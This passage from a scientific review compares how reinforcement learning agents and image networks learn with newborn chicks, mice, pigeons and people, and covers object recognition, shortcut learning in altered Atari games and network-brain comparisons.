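Pak and colleagues started from an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. The chicks lived in the same kind of chamber as those in the hidden-object study. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Wood used two objects and showed each from the front to some chicks and from the side to others.

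In the second week, the chick's own object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour on the other. The chick's object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle at which the chick had seen its own. A chick that grew up with the front of object A might have to choose between A from the side and B from the front. B was usually more similar, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had grown up with. To stay with A, the chick had to recognise something about the object that doesn't change with the angle.

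For the agents, Pak and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber, or digital twin, in a video game engine. Each agent had a simple body with a forward-facing camera that took 96 by 96 pixel images. It could move forwards or backwards, turn or stay still. Its network had two convolutional layers and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

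Each agent's only reward was internal and came from one of three curiosity methods, which reward new or surprising input. The team trained 26 agents per method in each of the four rearing conditions, 312 in all, for a million steps each. They then froze the agents' weights, to imitate the end of the period in which chicks imprint, and gave the agents the same tests as the chicks.

| Measure | Chicks | Agents |
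|---|---|---|
| Average share of time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new views | 87% | 5% |

An animal or agent with no preference would spend 50% of its time near each screen. Agents averaged 67% when their curiosity method rewarded errors in predicting the next view, but exactly 50% when it rewarded views unlike earlier ones. In the recognition test, 21% of the agents reliably chose the wrong object because it looked more like the picture they had grown up with.

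The 5% success rate may overstate what the agents learned, because a few of the 312 would have passed by luck if the researchers judged them by the same statistical threshold as chicks. But the test may also have hidden some ability, since passing it requires an agent both to tell the objects apart and to stay near the familiar one. Most of the agents didn't prefer their object even to a blank screen, so their failure to choose it over another object is weak evidence that they couldn't recognise it.

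The agents also differed far more from one another than the chicks did. Even agents with the same curiosity method and surroundings, differing only in initial weights and individual experience, developed quite different preferences, while nearly all the chicks developed the same ability. Pak and colleagues suggest that such reliable development may be a hallmark of biological intelligence.

### What image networks learn from a chick's views

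The chicks had very little to learn from, only a week with one rocking object. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) tested whether the chicks' success required built-in knowledge of objects by training networks on the same kind of views. They moved a camera at random through a virtual chamber, kept 10,000 pictures that contained the object, and trained ordinary convolutional networks on them without labels or rewards. Some of the networks used contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar activity for two altered copies of one picture and different activity for copies of different pictures.

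Because these networks can't show a preference by moving toward a screen, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the network's final activities and outputs "A" or "B" depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. It can classify new views accurately only if the network's activity already separates the two objects in a simple way.

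The chicks had scored 79% on the familiar view and 69% on new ones. The contrastive networks did about as well, even when the classifier had seen each object from only one range of angles. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, compared five learning methods and found that all five succeeded, with scores from 68.5% to 82.6%. Another network also reached the chicks' level although no error signal passed between its blocks of layers, so the result doesn't depend on backpropagation through the whole network.

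Convolution contributes a good deal to accuracy even before the network is trained. In the same study, a classifier attached to a 10-layer network with random weights scored 60.1%, and one attached to a random 34-layer network scored 76.1%, above the chicks' 69%. Training the networks raised the 10-layer score to 88.9% but the 34-layer score by only about four points, to roughly 80%.

These scores for networks and chicks can't be compared directly. The classifier learned from pictures labelled with the right answer, which the chicks never received, and in the main tests it had practised on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. A chick could also recognise its object but lose points by wandering to the other screen, which can't happen to a classifier.

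Pandey and colleagues trained some of their networks to treat pictures seen close together in time as views of the same thing. These networks tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks, which is stronger evidence of a likeness than an equal average. Like these networks, chicks depend on timing, since they need to see objects move slowly and smoothly to learn to recognise them properly.

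Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested vision transformers, which lack most of the help that convolution gives. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and has to learn how they relate, with no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Trained on 80,000 views from the virtual chamber, transformers also matched the chicks, though they scored about seven points below a convolutional network trained the same way. They scored above chance even when the researchers replaced the labelled classifier with a method that used no labels.

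The chamber therefore provides enough information for fairly general methods to learn what an object looks like from new angles. This is evidence against the view that such learning requires innate knowledge of objects. It doesn't show that chicks lack that knowledge, because two learners can reach the same result in different ways.

Pak and colleagues conclude that their agents' visual layers weren't the problem, and suspect the parts responsible for memory, decisions and action. But the successful convolutional networks had at least ten layers and learned by comparing pictures, whereas the agents had two and learned from rewards for novelty. A reward for novelty gives an agent no reason to treat the front and side of an object as the same thing, and might even train it to treat them as different. The learning goal could therefore explain the gap between agents and chicks as well as the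 parts they suspect. Justin Wood later reported that virtual chicks do develop the real chicks' recognition skills when they learn by predicting what comes next, which also suggests that the learning goal is responsible.

### An object and its background

In another experiment, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) gave the agents an incentive to be near their object. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* used results from 35 chicks that had spent their first five days with one object turning in front of one background picture. The tests showed this object and a new one on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds.

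The object and its background had always appeared together, so a chick could have learned either or both. The four kinds of test distinguish these possibilities:

| Familiar object appears on | New object appears on | Choice of a learner that knows the object | Choice of a learner that knows only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background | New background | Familiar object | Familiar object |
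| New background | Familiar background | Familiar object | New object |
| Familiar background | Familiar background | Familiar object | No preference |
| New background | New background | Familiar object | No preference |

The chicks chose the familiar object well above chance in all four. They also recognised it when it had turned up to 60 degrees from its usual position.

This time the agents received a reward for keeping the object large in their view. If it filled a quarter of the picture, the reward for that step was 0.25. All the agents with the basic network, which had three convolutional layers, learned to approach the object, but they performed at chance when both objects had the familiar background and when both had a new one. In the tests with the familiar background, only the new object was unusual, so the agents had apparently learned to approach the background and whatever was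 in front of it. Garimella and colleagues tried several other networks in the same virtual body, and none solved the task.

The reward can explain part of this failure, though motivation can't. The reward depended on how large the object looked, and walking towards the background also made the object look larger, so the agents could get the full reward without separating the two. The chicks had no better evidence than the agents about which one mattered, yet every chick followed the object. They may hatch with this tendency or learn it from the way an object moves against a still scene, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

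### Mouse vs. AI

In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) gave mice and agents the same foraging task. The mouse runs on a floating ball with its head held still, surrounded by screens that show a virtual landscape with trees, grass and moving shadows. A grey object appears up to 30 degrees to the left or right. It is about as bright as its surroundings, so it doesn't stand out. The mouse earns a drop of water if it reaches the object within five seconds.

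Mice needed about 13 training sessions to become experts, which meant reaching the object in at least 70% of trials at the full distance. The agents moved through the same landscape, using a small greyscale image from the mouse's point of view. They received 20 points for reaching the object and lost one point for each step that didn't reach it.

The researchers turned the task into a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Entrants could train their agents in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested the agents with three other visual disturbances that the entrants hadn't seen. An agent's score was the average of its mean success rate across all conditions and its success rate in the worst one. An agent that reached the object 90% of the time on average but only 40% in its worst condition would score 65%.

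According to Schneider and colleagues, expert mice kept succeeding under difficult conditions, while the simple agents supplied with the competition often failed. The entrants did much better. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe how their team won with a network that had even fewer convolutional layers than DQN's. The table compares this network with others they tried.

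| Network | Mean success | Worst condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers, with gating and rescaled input | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% |
| Two convolutional layers alone | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% |
| Four layers | 91.4% | 84% | 87.7% |
| 24 layers | 81.0% | 51% | 66.0% |

Gating, which lets a network turn down some of its signals, added only 0.2 points on its own. Rescaling the input, which reduces the effect of overall changes in brightness, added another 3.6 points. Training the four-layer network on pictures with artificial rain, darkness and other alterations lowered its score to 59.8%, perhaps because the alterations didn't resemble the disturbances in the test.

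Even in its worst condition, the winning agent succeeded more often than the 70% required of an expert mouse in clear conditions, but this doesn't show that it learns better. It trained for about 1.75 million steps and could practise in fog, which the mice's training schedule didn't include. The mice also stopped trying once they had drunk enough. On the other hand, the recorded mice were at least 18 weeks old and had used their eyes all their lives, whereas the agent started with no experience. The competition gave mice and agents the same tests but, unlike the chick experiments, didn't try to give them equal experience.

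The organisers also ran a second contest, in which entrants tried to predict the activity of neurons in the mice's visual cortex. They released recordings of 19,746 neurons and withheld recordings of more than 50,000 others for the final test. They fed the scenes the mice had seen to each agent's network, without changing its weights, and fitted an encoding model to predict each neuron's activity from the network's. The score was the average correlation between predicted and actual activity.

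Pham and colleagues won this contest too, but with a different network that had 16 convolutional layers and almost 13 times as many weights. It scored 0.1517, against 0.1451 for a version of their small network. They think a small network is robust because it has less capacity to memorise how the training scenes looked, and because finding one grey object doesn't take many stages of processing. A mouse's visual cortex serves many other purposes, so a network may need more varied features to predict the cortex's activity, even if those features are useless for the task.

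The explanation is plausible, but the contest supports it only weakly. Versions of the large network saved at different points in training scored between 0.1467 and 0.1517, a range almost as wide as its lead over the small one. All the correlations are also low, perhaps partly because the activity of visual neurons changes when a mouse runs or pays attention, while the networks receive only pictures.

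The robustness results are much clearer. Together, the two contests show that the agent that copes best with a new scene isn't necessarily the one whose activity best predicts that of a mouse's neurons.

### Tests from comparative psychology

Comparative psychologists have devised many tests that don't depend on language, so they suit artificial agents. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) presents a virtual laboratory for such tests. An agent or a person moves through a walled arena that can contain food, barriers, ramps, buttons and harmful zones. The reward falls slowly with time, so both benefit from finding food quickly, as a hungry animal does.

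In a foraging test, a virtual tree drops ten pieces of food and the agent has to collect them. Voudouris and colleagues trained a PPO agent and Dreamer-v3, a model-based agent with 200 million weights, for a million steps each. Both did far better than an agent moving at random, and Dreamer-v3 did about as well as a program with hand-written rules for heading towards food.

The agents had more difficulty with a version of the chamber in which B. F. Skinner's animals pressed a lever for food. The agent had to press a button and then fetch the food that appeared. PPO never learned to press the button when it always started from a random place. The researchers then tried what animal trainers call shaping. They started the agent right in front of the button, where it would probably press it by accident, and moved the starting point further away in stages. With shaping, PPO succeeded in some trials,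 though not significantly more often than an agent moving at random. Dreamer-v3 learned either way but did significantly better with shaping. So the order of an agent's experiences can affect how well it learns, even when the total amount of experience stays the same.

The largest test is a set of 900 tasks in ten levels, from finding food in an open space to using objects as tools. Developers competed on these tasks in 2019 without seeing them beforehand. Voudouris and colleagues compared the two best agents from that competition with PPO, Dreamer-v3 and 59 children aged 6 to 10, who each played a selection of the tasks.

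The children did better overall than any of the agents, but the two competition winners beat the children at finding food in the open and roughly matched them on tasks that involved choosing between rewards. Even though their training had included one of the three versions of every task, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition and PPO 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random.

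Voudouris and colleagues did not try to equalise the agents' and children's experience. The agents practised for 25 million steps in the arena, while the children had years of everyday experience outside it. The lead author and others had collected the children's results for an earlier study. No animals took part.

The object permanence tests show why a low score in the arena is hard to interpret. In one task, the player sees food in the middle of a harmful zone. The lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall, and the player has to work out where it went. The object permanence tasks were difficult for every agent, but also for the children. A six-year-old knows that hidden objects still exist, so the tasks must require something more, such as remembering a location while steering through the arena. An agent may fail for the same reason.

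Newborn chicks pass simpler tests of object permanence, even chicks that Wood and colleagues raised with evidence against it. A fair comparison with an agent would need a test that is equally simple to take part in. The children's results help identify tasks that are harder to take part in.

### What a body contributes

One objection to all these experiments is that a simulated body is too crude. A chick and an agent can receive quite different input in the same chamber. Unlike the agent that collected pictures for Pandey and colleagues, a chick sees its own wings and feet. It also bends, stretches and tilts its head, so it sees an object from more positions than a camera on a simple virtual body does.

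Chicks and agents also receive different amounts of input. Lee and colleagues, using an estimate that brains learn from what they see about ten times a second, calculate that a newborn gets 864,000 pictures in 24 hours of looking. A chick that sleeps half the time would get about 3 million in its first week, while the agents in the virtual chamber had a million steps. More steps might have helped the agents, but networks trained on 10,000 pictures learned to recognise the object, so a shortage of pictures is unlikely to be the main reason the agents failed. Those networks went through their pictures hundreds of times, so it is again unclear what equal experience would mean.

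*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people and DQN with mice that had explored a branching maze in complete darkness. The people played a virtual version that showed only a step or two ahead. In an hour, the mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards and the people 16.4. About 30% of the mice and about 30% of the people suddenly began to find their way much more efficiently. On their first trip, both also took less time to return home than to reach the reward (4.5 minutes against 8.1 for the mice), so they had probably kept some track of where home was.

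DQN received only a description of what lay immediately in front, behind and on either side, and it never collected a reward. Many places in the maze look the same from close up, and DQN has no memory of the turns it has taken. When the researchers added DQN's position and the direction it was facing to this description, it learned the best route within 100,000 steps.

A mouse can estimate its position from its own movements, and the extra input gave DQN a substitute for this sense. DQN therefore failed without that input mostly because of its limited information and memory, not its learning rule. Even with the input, DQN learned slowly. A person who never paused could cross only about 5,400 squares of the virtual maze in an hour, roughly an eighteenth of the steps DQN took, although DQN's steps also include turns.

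Having a body can also put an animal at a disadvantage. The mice in the foraging task had their heads held still, so when the landscape turned, they saw a turn that their sense of balance didn't register. An agent with only a camera has no such conflict between senses.

Researchers in the chick laboratory now treat the body as part of the explanation. In a conference talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood (2026) reported that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when general-purpose networks control bodies with a suitable structure. On this view, some of what looks like innate knowledge could come from the way a body selects and organises what its brain receives. The animal would still have this structure at birth, but in its eyes, neck and legs rather than in the wiring of its visual system.

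### Whether larger networks would help

The agents in the virtual chick chamber had tiny networks by current standards, so their failure can't show what deep reinforcement learning in general can do. But the other results give little reason to expect that larger networks alone would match the animals. After training, the 10-layer image network recognised objects better than the 34-layer one. In the foraging competition, the smallest network coped best with new conditions. Dreamer-v3 did much better than PPO in the Animal-AI arena, but it also learns a model of its surroundings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two winners from 2019, which used customised versions of PPO and specially designed sequences of training tasks, did better than Dreamer-v3.

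Larger networks might do better if their training also did more to encourage learning about objects. The agents that approached the background could collect their full reward without detecting where the object ended, and more layers wouldn't have changed that. Pandey and colleagues trained their image networks without reward. Those networks learned to recognise an object from new angles because their training required them to find what different pictures had in common.

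## What the agent has learned when the game is changed

Some agents in the virtual chick chamber earned their full reward by approaching the background instead of the object. Researchers call a cue like that background a shortcut. It works in training but isn't what the task is about, so a learner that relies on it fails when conditions change. High Atari scores can also depend on shortcuts. Researchers look for them by changing a game after an agent has mastered it and seeing whether the agent can still play.

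### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. An agent can play well by watching the ball. The game's built-in opponent also follows the ball, with a slight delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation of more than 99% between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore tell how high the ball is by looking at either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

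They noticed this because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A program lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to play from this information, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. In Pong, the tree's moves depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

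An ordinary deep network has no such tree to read, so the team tested PPO and DQN agents by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play.

Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's decisions, had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were playing properly. These maps show which parts of the picture matter, but not how the network uses them. For example, an agent might judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and use the ball itself only to judge when it will arrive.

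A screen with a missing paddle is also unlike anything in training, which alone might make a network fail. The SCoBots provide better evidence, because when Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, the resulting agents could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. A player can therefore do well without knowing where the opponent is, and the original agents relied on its paddle as a convenient cue rather than a necessary one.

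### Easier versions of Atari games

Researchers had altered games before. In 2018 Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling showed that DQN agents did badly on harder versions of games they had learned. CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020) generate new levels automatically, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. But a low score in a harder game is difficult to interpret, because people would probably do worse too.

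Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore looked mainly at changes that make games easier or shouldn't matter. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. In Pong, for example, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position while the ball moves towards the agent, so the paddle stands still after each of the opponent's shots. HackAtari includes more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

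The team tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels on 32 variations of 17 games. Four were DQN and later relatives of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), and the other two were PPO and a related method, IMPALA. All had trained on the normal games for 200 million frames, and none could learn anything more during the tests. The researchers measured the change in performance relative to random play:

change = (variant gain − normal gain) / normal gain

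Each gain is the agent's score minus the score of random play in the same version of the game. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, so its gain fell by 86%, from 39.6 to 5.6. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, so its gain fell by only 10%.

To check that the variants were easier, the team also recruited people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal version followed by one variant, for 15 minutes each. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 people who finished, with eight or nine per game. The others had stopped playing properly or had technical problems. The table gives average scores in the normal game and in the variant.

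| Game | What changed | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | The cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | The ice floes are lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
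| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | The opponent stands still after its shots | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders | The shields are three pixels further right | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People did better in 13 of the 15 variants than in the normal games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where extra police cars chased them, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because they were tired or had learned routes that only worked in the first maze. DQN outscored the people in 14 of the 15 normal games but in only two of the variants.

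### Why the scores fell

The drops have different causes, and Space Invaders is the clearest case of a shortcut. Moving the shields by three pixels doesn't change the task, and people may not even notice. DQN still lost about 91% of its gain over random play, compared with only about 19% for PPO, so DQN's skill must have depended on exactly where things were on the screen.

The colour changes are harder to interpret. DQN's input is greyscale, so a colour change that people can easily ignore could make an object fainter or make two objects look alike to the agent. In Boxing, the agent may have had trouble telling which boxer it controlled.

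In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her baby from monkeys, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Such an agent has nothing to do once the monkeys are gone. It learned to do what the score rewarded, but the score was a poor measure of progress toward the rescue. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the baby, their SCoBots completed the level.

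Some variants also change how many points a player can get. In the altered version of Asterix, random play scored about nine times as much as in the normal game, so people's fifteenfold improvement is a poor measure of how well they adapted. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) cautions that comparisons are ambiguous when a change alters the goal or the best strategy.

The comparison with people has a weakness too. Everyone played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes with the normal game, and no group played the normal game a second time. Tsividis and colleagues found that Frostbite players improve quickly in their first few minutes, so practice must account for some of the higher scores. People could also learn during the 15 minutes they spent on the variant, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. The study therefore gives good evidence of what the networks had stored,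 but not of how fast they would recover with more training.

### Which agents coped best

IMPALA had the best average of the pixel-based agents in the variants, above the level of expert players. But it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people played, and scored zero in four of them. The average is an interquartile mean, which partly hides these failures.

Blüml and colleagues suggest several reasons for IMPALA's relative success, including its more complex network, its smoother updates and its use of many copies playing at once. IMPALA differed from DQN in all of these respects, so the tests can't show which one mattered. Comparing them with PPO might have helped to separate these factors, but the paper describes PPO's network inconsistently, once as like DQN's and once as like IMPALA's.

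SCoBots had the smallest drop overall, about 20%. Agents that receive objects instead of pixels have an obvious advantage when only colours change. One such agent received plain masks marking where the objects were and scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its boxer was red, while PPO fell from 99 to −1 with the colour change. But the agents with object inputs also scored nothing in Kangaroo without the monkeys, because they had only learned to punch them.

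The way an agent receives the positions of objects also affects what it learns. In Asterix, the player runs along horizontal platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose the player is in row 1, column 0, with a cauldron in row 1, column 5, and later in row 3, column 4, with a cauldron in row 3, column 9. The player should run right both times, but a network that receives screen coordinates gets different numbers each time and has to learn the response twice. If the input instead gives the cauldron's position relative to the player, it is 0 rows and 5 columns away in both cases.

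Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same network on 13 games with either screen coordinates or relative positions as input. In the HackAtari variants, the network lost 30% of its performance with screen coordinates but only 4% with relative positions, although it had never trained on a variant.

Measuring positions from a chosen object is a prior that engineers built in, much like convolution. It helped because most of these games depend mainly on where things are relative to the player. The agents still had considerable help, since a program read the objects from the game's memory and the designers chose which object to measure from.

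### Pigeons and Clever Hans

Animals, like agents, can pick up correlations instead of understanding their tasks. The most famous example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the person who asked the question. Questioners moved their heads slightly, without knowing it, when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping. He failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer.

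Pfungst's test worked the same way as hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong. Hans got rewards for stopping at the right number, and the questioner's movements were as good a guide to that number as the opponent's paddle is to the ball's position.

Relying on correlations doesn't necessarily make a learner fragile, either. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) describes research on pigeons, which learn mostly by association, as in classical and instrumental conditioning. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons got food for pecking at photographs with people in them. They learned to pick out these photographs even when the people were partly hidden.

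Ed Wasserman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, gave pigeons and students a harder task. They had to sort discs marked with parallel black lines that varied in width and tilt. The pigeons learned the categories through practice. The students looked for a rule, and several failed. Most of the others succeeded only after they gave up looking for one, and they couldn't easily explain what they had learned.

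Wasserman also helped train pigeons to read medical images. According to Crair, they detected cancerous tissue as accurately as experienced doctors. The 2015 study by Richard Levenson, Wasserman and others found that the pigeons could classify new pictures of breast tissue. But when they had to judge suspicious masses in mammograms, they only memorised the training pictures and failed on new ones. They had performed well in training on both tasks, so the difference appeared only when they were tested on new pictures.

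Researchers who study animals disagree about how much association can explain. Johan Lind, a biologist at Stockholm University, describes an "associative learning paradox" in which biologists often dismiss association as too simple to produce complex behaviour in animals, while computer scientists celebrate it for producing humanlike behaviour in machines. In one recent dispute, researchers credited crows with true statistical inference, and a group of psychologists then reproduced the birds' performance with a simple reinforcement learning model. The crows may have learned in some other way, but their performance alone can't rule out the simple model's explanation.

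The failures in altered Atari games don't neatly separate agents from animals. Learning by association can't fully explain DQN's fragility, because pigeons learn that way and can still recognise new examples. A pigeon also has an evolved visual system and a lifetime of seeing things from different distances and in different light, while DQN has been trained on only one game. In the foraging task, both the mice and the best artificial agents kept finding their target through fog and other visual disturbances.

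### Agents that return to food

DQN could do well with a memory of a quarter of a second because most of what it needed was on the screen. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, where an agent needs to remember much more. It is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Cows run out in places where the agent has eaten them, so it has to move on and come back later. At each step it receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below.

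The agents learned by PPO, a model-free method, and their recurrent networks had internal loops that served as memory. Each episode took place in a new arena, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a layout.

In an unfamiliar arena, trained agents first made widening loops around their starting point, rather like ants and bees searching for their nest. Later they went straight back to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Like the lever-playing network, they did this with fixed weights. Agents without recurrent memory did much worse and got stuck moving in small circles.

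Simmons-Edler and colleagues also estimated an agent's position from its network's internal activity. Their estimates were better than chance for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and in the future. They describe this behaviour as planning-like and argue that it doesn't require an explicit model of the world.

This is good evidence that model-free training can produce more than fixed reactions to what is in view, but weaker evidence of planning. An agent halfway round a habitual loop also has a predictable future, even if it has not compared routes. Blocking its usual path would be a better test, since an agent that plans should take a good detour straight away.

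The researchers had also trained the network to predict its own position, so the position information didn't come from reward alone. Without this second task, they could no longer work out the agent's position better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The agents trained for 3 billion steps and saw a simple grid, so they didn't have to pick objects out of a picture.

### Whether wider training helps

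An agent that fails at Pong when its opponent stands still never had to distinguish the ball's position from that of the opponent's paddle. In the normal game, tracking either one earns almost the same score, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the ball. The failure therefore reflects the training as much as the learner. It shows what the agent's skill depended on, but the same learning rule might have produced a better skill with different training.

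Suppose the opponent stood still in half of the training games. An agent that followed the paddle would score about 19 when the opponent moved and −15 when it stood still, for an average of 2. An agent that watched the ball could score close to 19 in both cases, so training would now reward watching the ball.

More varied training should therefore remove a shortcut if it includes situations where the shortcut fails. Other kinds of variety may not help. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different CoinRun levels, all with a coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

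The problem persists in newer tests. *JAXtari* recreates Atari games so that they run much faster and are easier to change. PPO agents trained on the normal versions of 15 games did worse on most of the altered versions, including easier ones. The paper proposes randomly varying the games' rules and appearance during training, which the faster versions make practical, but it doesn't test the idea. Someone would also have to decide what to vary, and before 2024 few people would have thought of varying how Pong's opponent moves.

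The success of large reasoning models in new games suggests that much broader training can reduce the need to foresee each shortcut. The title of the HackAtari study is therefore too broad to apply to deep reinforcement learning as a whole. The study's agents had each learned a single game, and little of that skill carried over when the game changed.

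## Whether the agent's internal representations match the brain's

An agent that fails when a game changes could still represent the normal game much as a brain does. Behavioural tests show what a skill depends on, but researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out how it represents a situation while it plays. Several groups have compared this activity with brain recordings from people, monkeys and mice.

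### DQN's map of its own states

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues examined DQN's internal activity without using brain data. They let the agent play Space Invaders for two hours and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer, which gives 512 numbers for each screen. They then used t-SNE, which plots each list of numbers as a point on a flat map and is designed to keep similar lists close together.

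DQN's representations of screens that looked alike were mostly close together. Its representations of some screens that looked quite different were also close together, when it predicted about the same reward from them. For example, the bunkers hardly matter near the end of a level, so DQN represented screens with different bunkers in similar ways. It also gave high values to both full and nearly empty screens, because it had learned that clearing the last invaders brings a new full screen.

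DQN's design encourages this grouping. Each action value is a weighted sum of the 512 activities, so screens can share a pattern of activity only if they have the same values. The map shows that the network learned to group screens partly by their value. When the researchers added screens from a person's play, these formed a similar structure, so the network's representations weren't limited to situations from its own play. That matters for the brain studies, which feed the network the screens a person saw.

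### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Most of the studies with people use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. The signal lags several seconds behind the neurons' activity, and each voxel contains a great many neurons. People play a game in the scanner, and the researchers later feed the same screens to a trained network. This gives them the voxel signals and the network's activity for each moment of play.

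An encoding model predicts the brain's activity from the network's. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and the best fit for one voxel is 2 × A + B. On a new screen where A is 2 and B is 3, the model predicts an activity of 7. Researchers test the model on a part of the recording they left out of the fitting, by correlating its predictions with the real activity. The square of the correlation is roughly the share of the variation the model explains, so a correlation of 0.1 means about 1%.

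Representational similarity analysis tests whether situations that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain, without matching units to voxels. The table gives invented distances between three screens of Enduro, a car race that continues through day and night. A larger number means a greater difference.

| Pair of screens | Pixels | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
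| Car on the left by day, car on the left at night | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Car on the left by day, car on the right by day | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Car on the left at night, car on the right by day | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The three pairs are in the same order in the network as in the brain, so the rank correlation between the two is 1. In the pixels, the first two pairs are swapped because nightfall changes more of the picture than a car's position does, so the rank correlation with the brain is only 0.5.

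The choice of comparison method affects how closely a network appears to match the brain. An encoding model can give a unit a weight of zero, so it can ignore anything in the network that has no counterpart in the brain. Similarity analysis normally counts every unit, including those with no counterpart. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) notes little consensus on which method is correct.

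### DQN and people playing Atari games

In *Using deep reinforcement learning*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people while they played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. Each person played each game for 1.5 hours. The researchers had trained a separate DQN on each game without any human data.

A simple classifier could use DQN's hidden layers to tell whether a person playing the game was moving left or right. It was correct 84% of the time in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing.

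The layers also predicted activity along the dorsal visual stream, which runs from the back of the brain to the parietal lobe and helps guide movement. The predictions were good in the posterior parietal cortex, at the end of this stream, and extended to areas that control movement. They were worse in the ventral stream, which is more important for recognising objects.

Any description of the screen might predict some of this activity, so Cross and colleagues tried several alternatives:

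- the players' button presses
- a linear summary of the pixels
- a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct screens without using rewards or actions
- a DQN trained on one of the other games

In five of the six people, the DQN trained on the game they were playing predicted brain activity better than any of these alternatives. The autoencoder and the DQN trained on another game also did better than the linear summary, so part of the match comes from complex processing of the picture, whatever the network was trained to do.

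For Pong, the team labelled the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity in every frame. Distances between frames based on these labels correlated at only 0.06 with distances based on pixels, but at about 0.54 with distances in DQN's last two hidden layers. Brain activity also reflected the labels in all six people and in every region the team tested.

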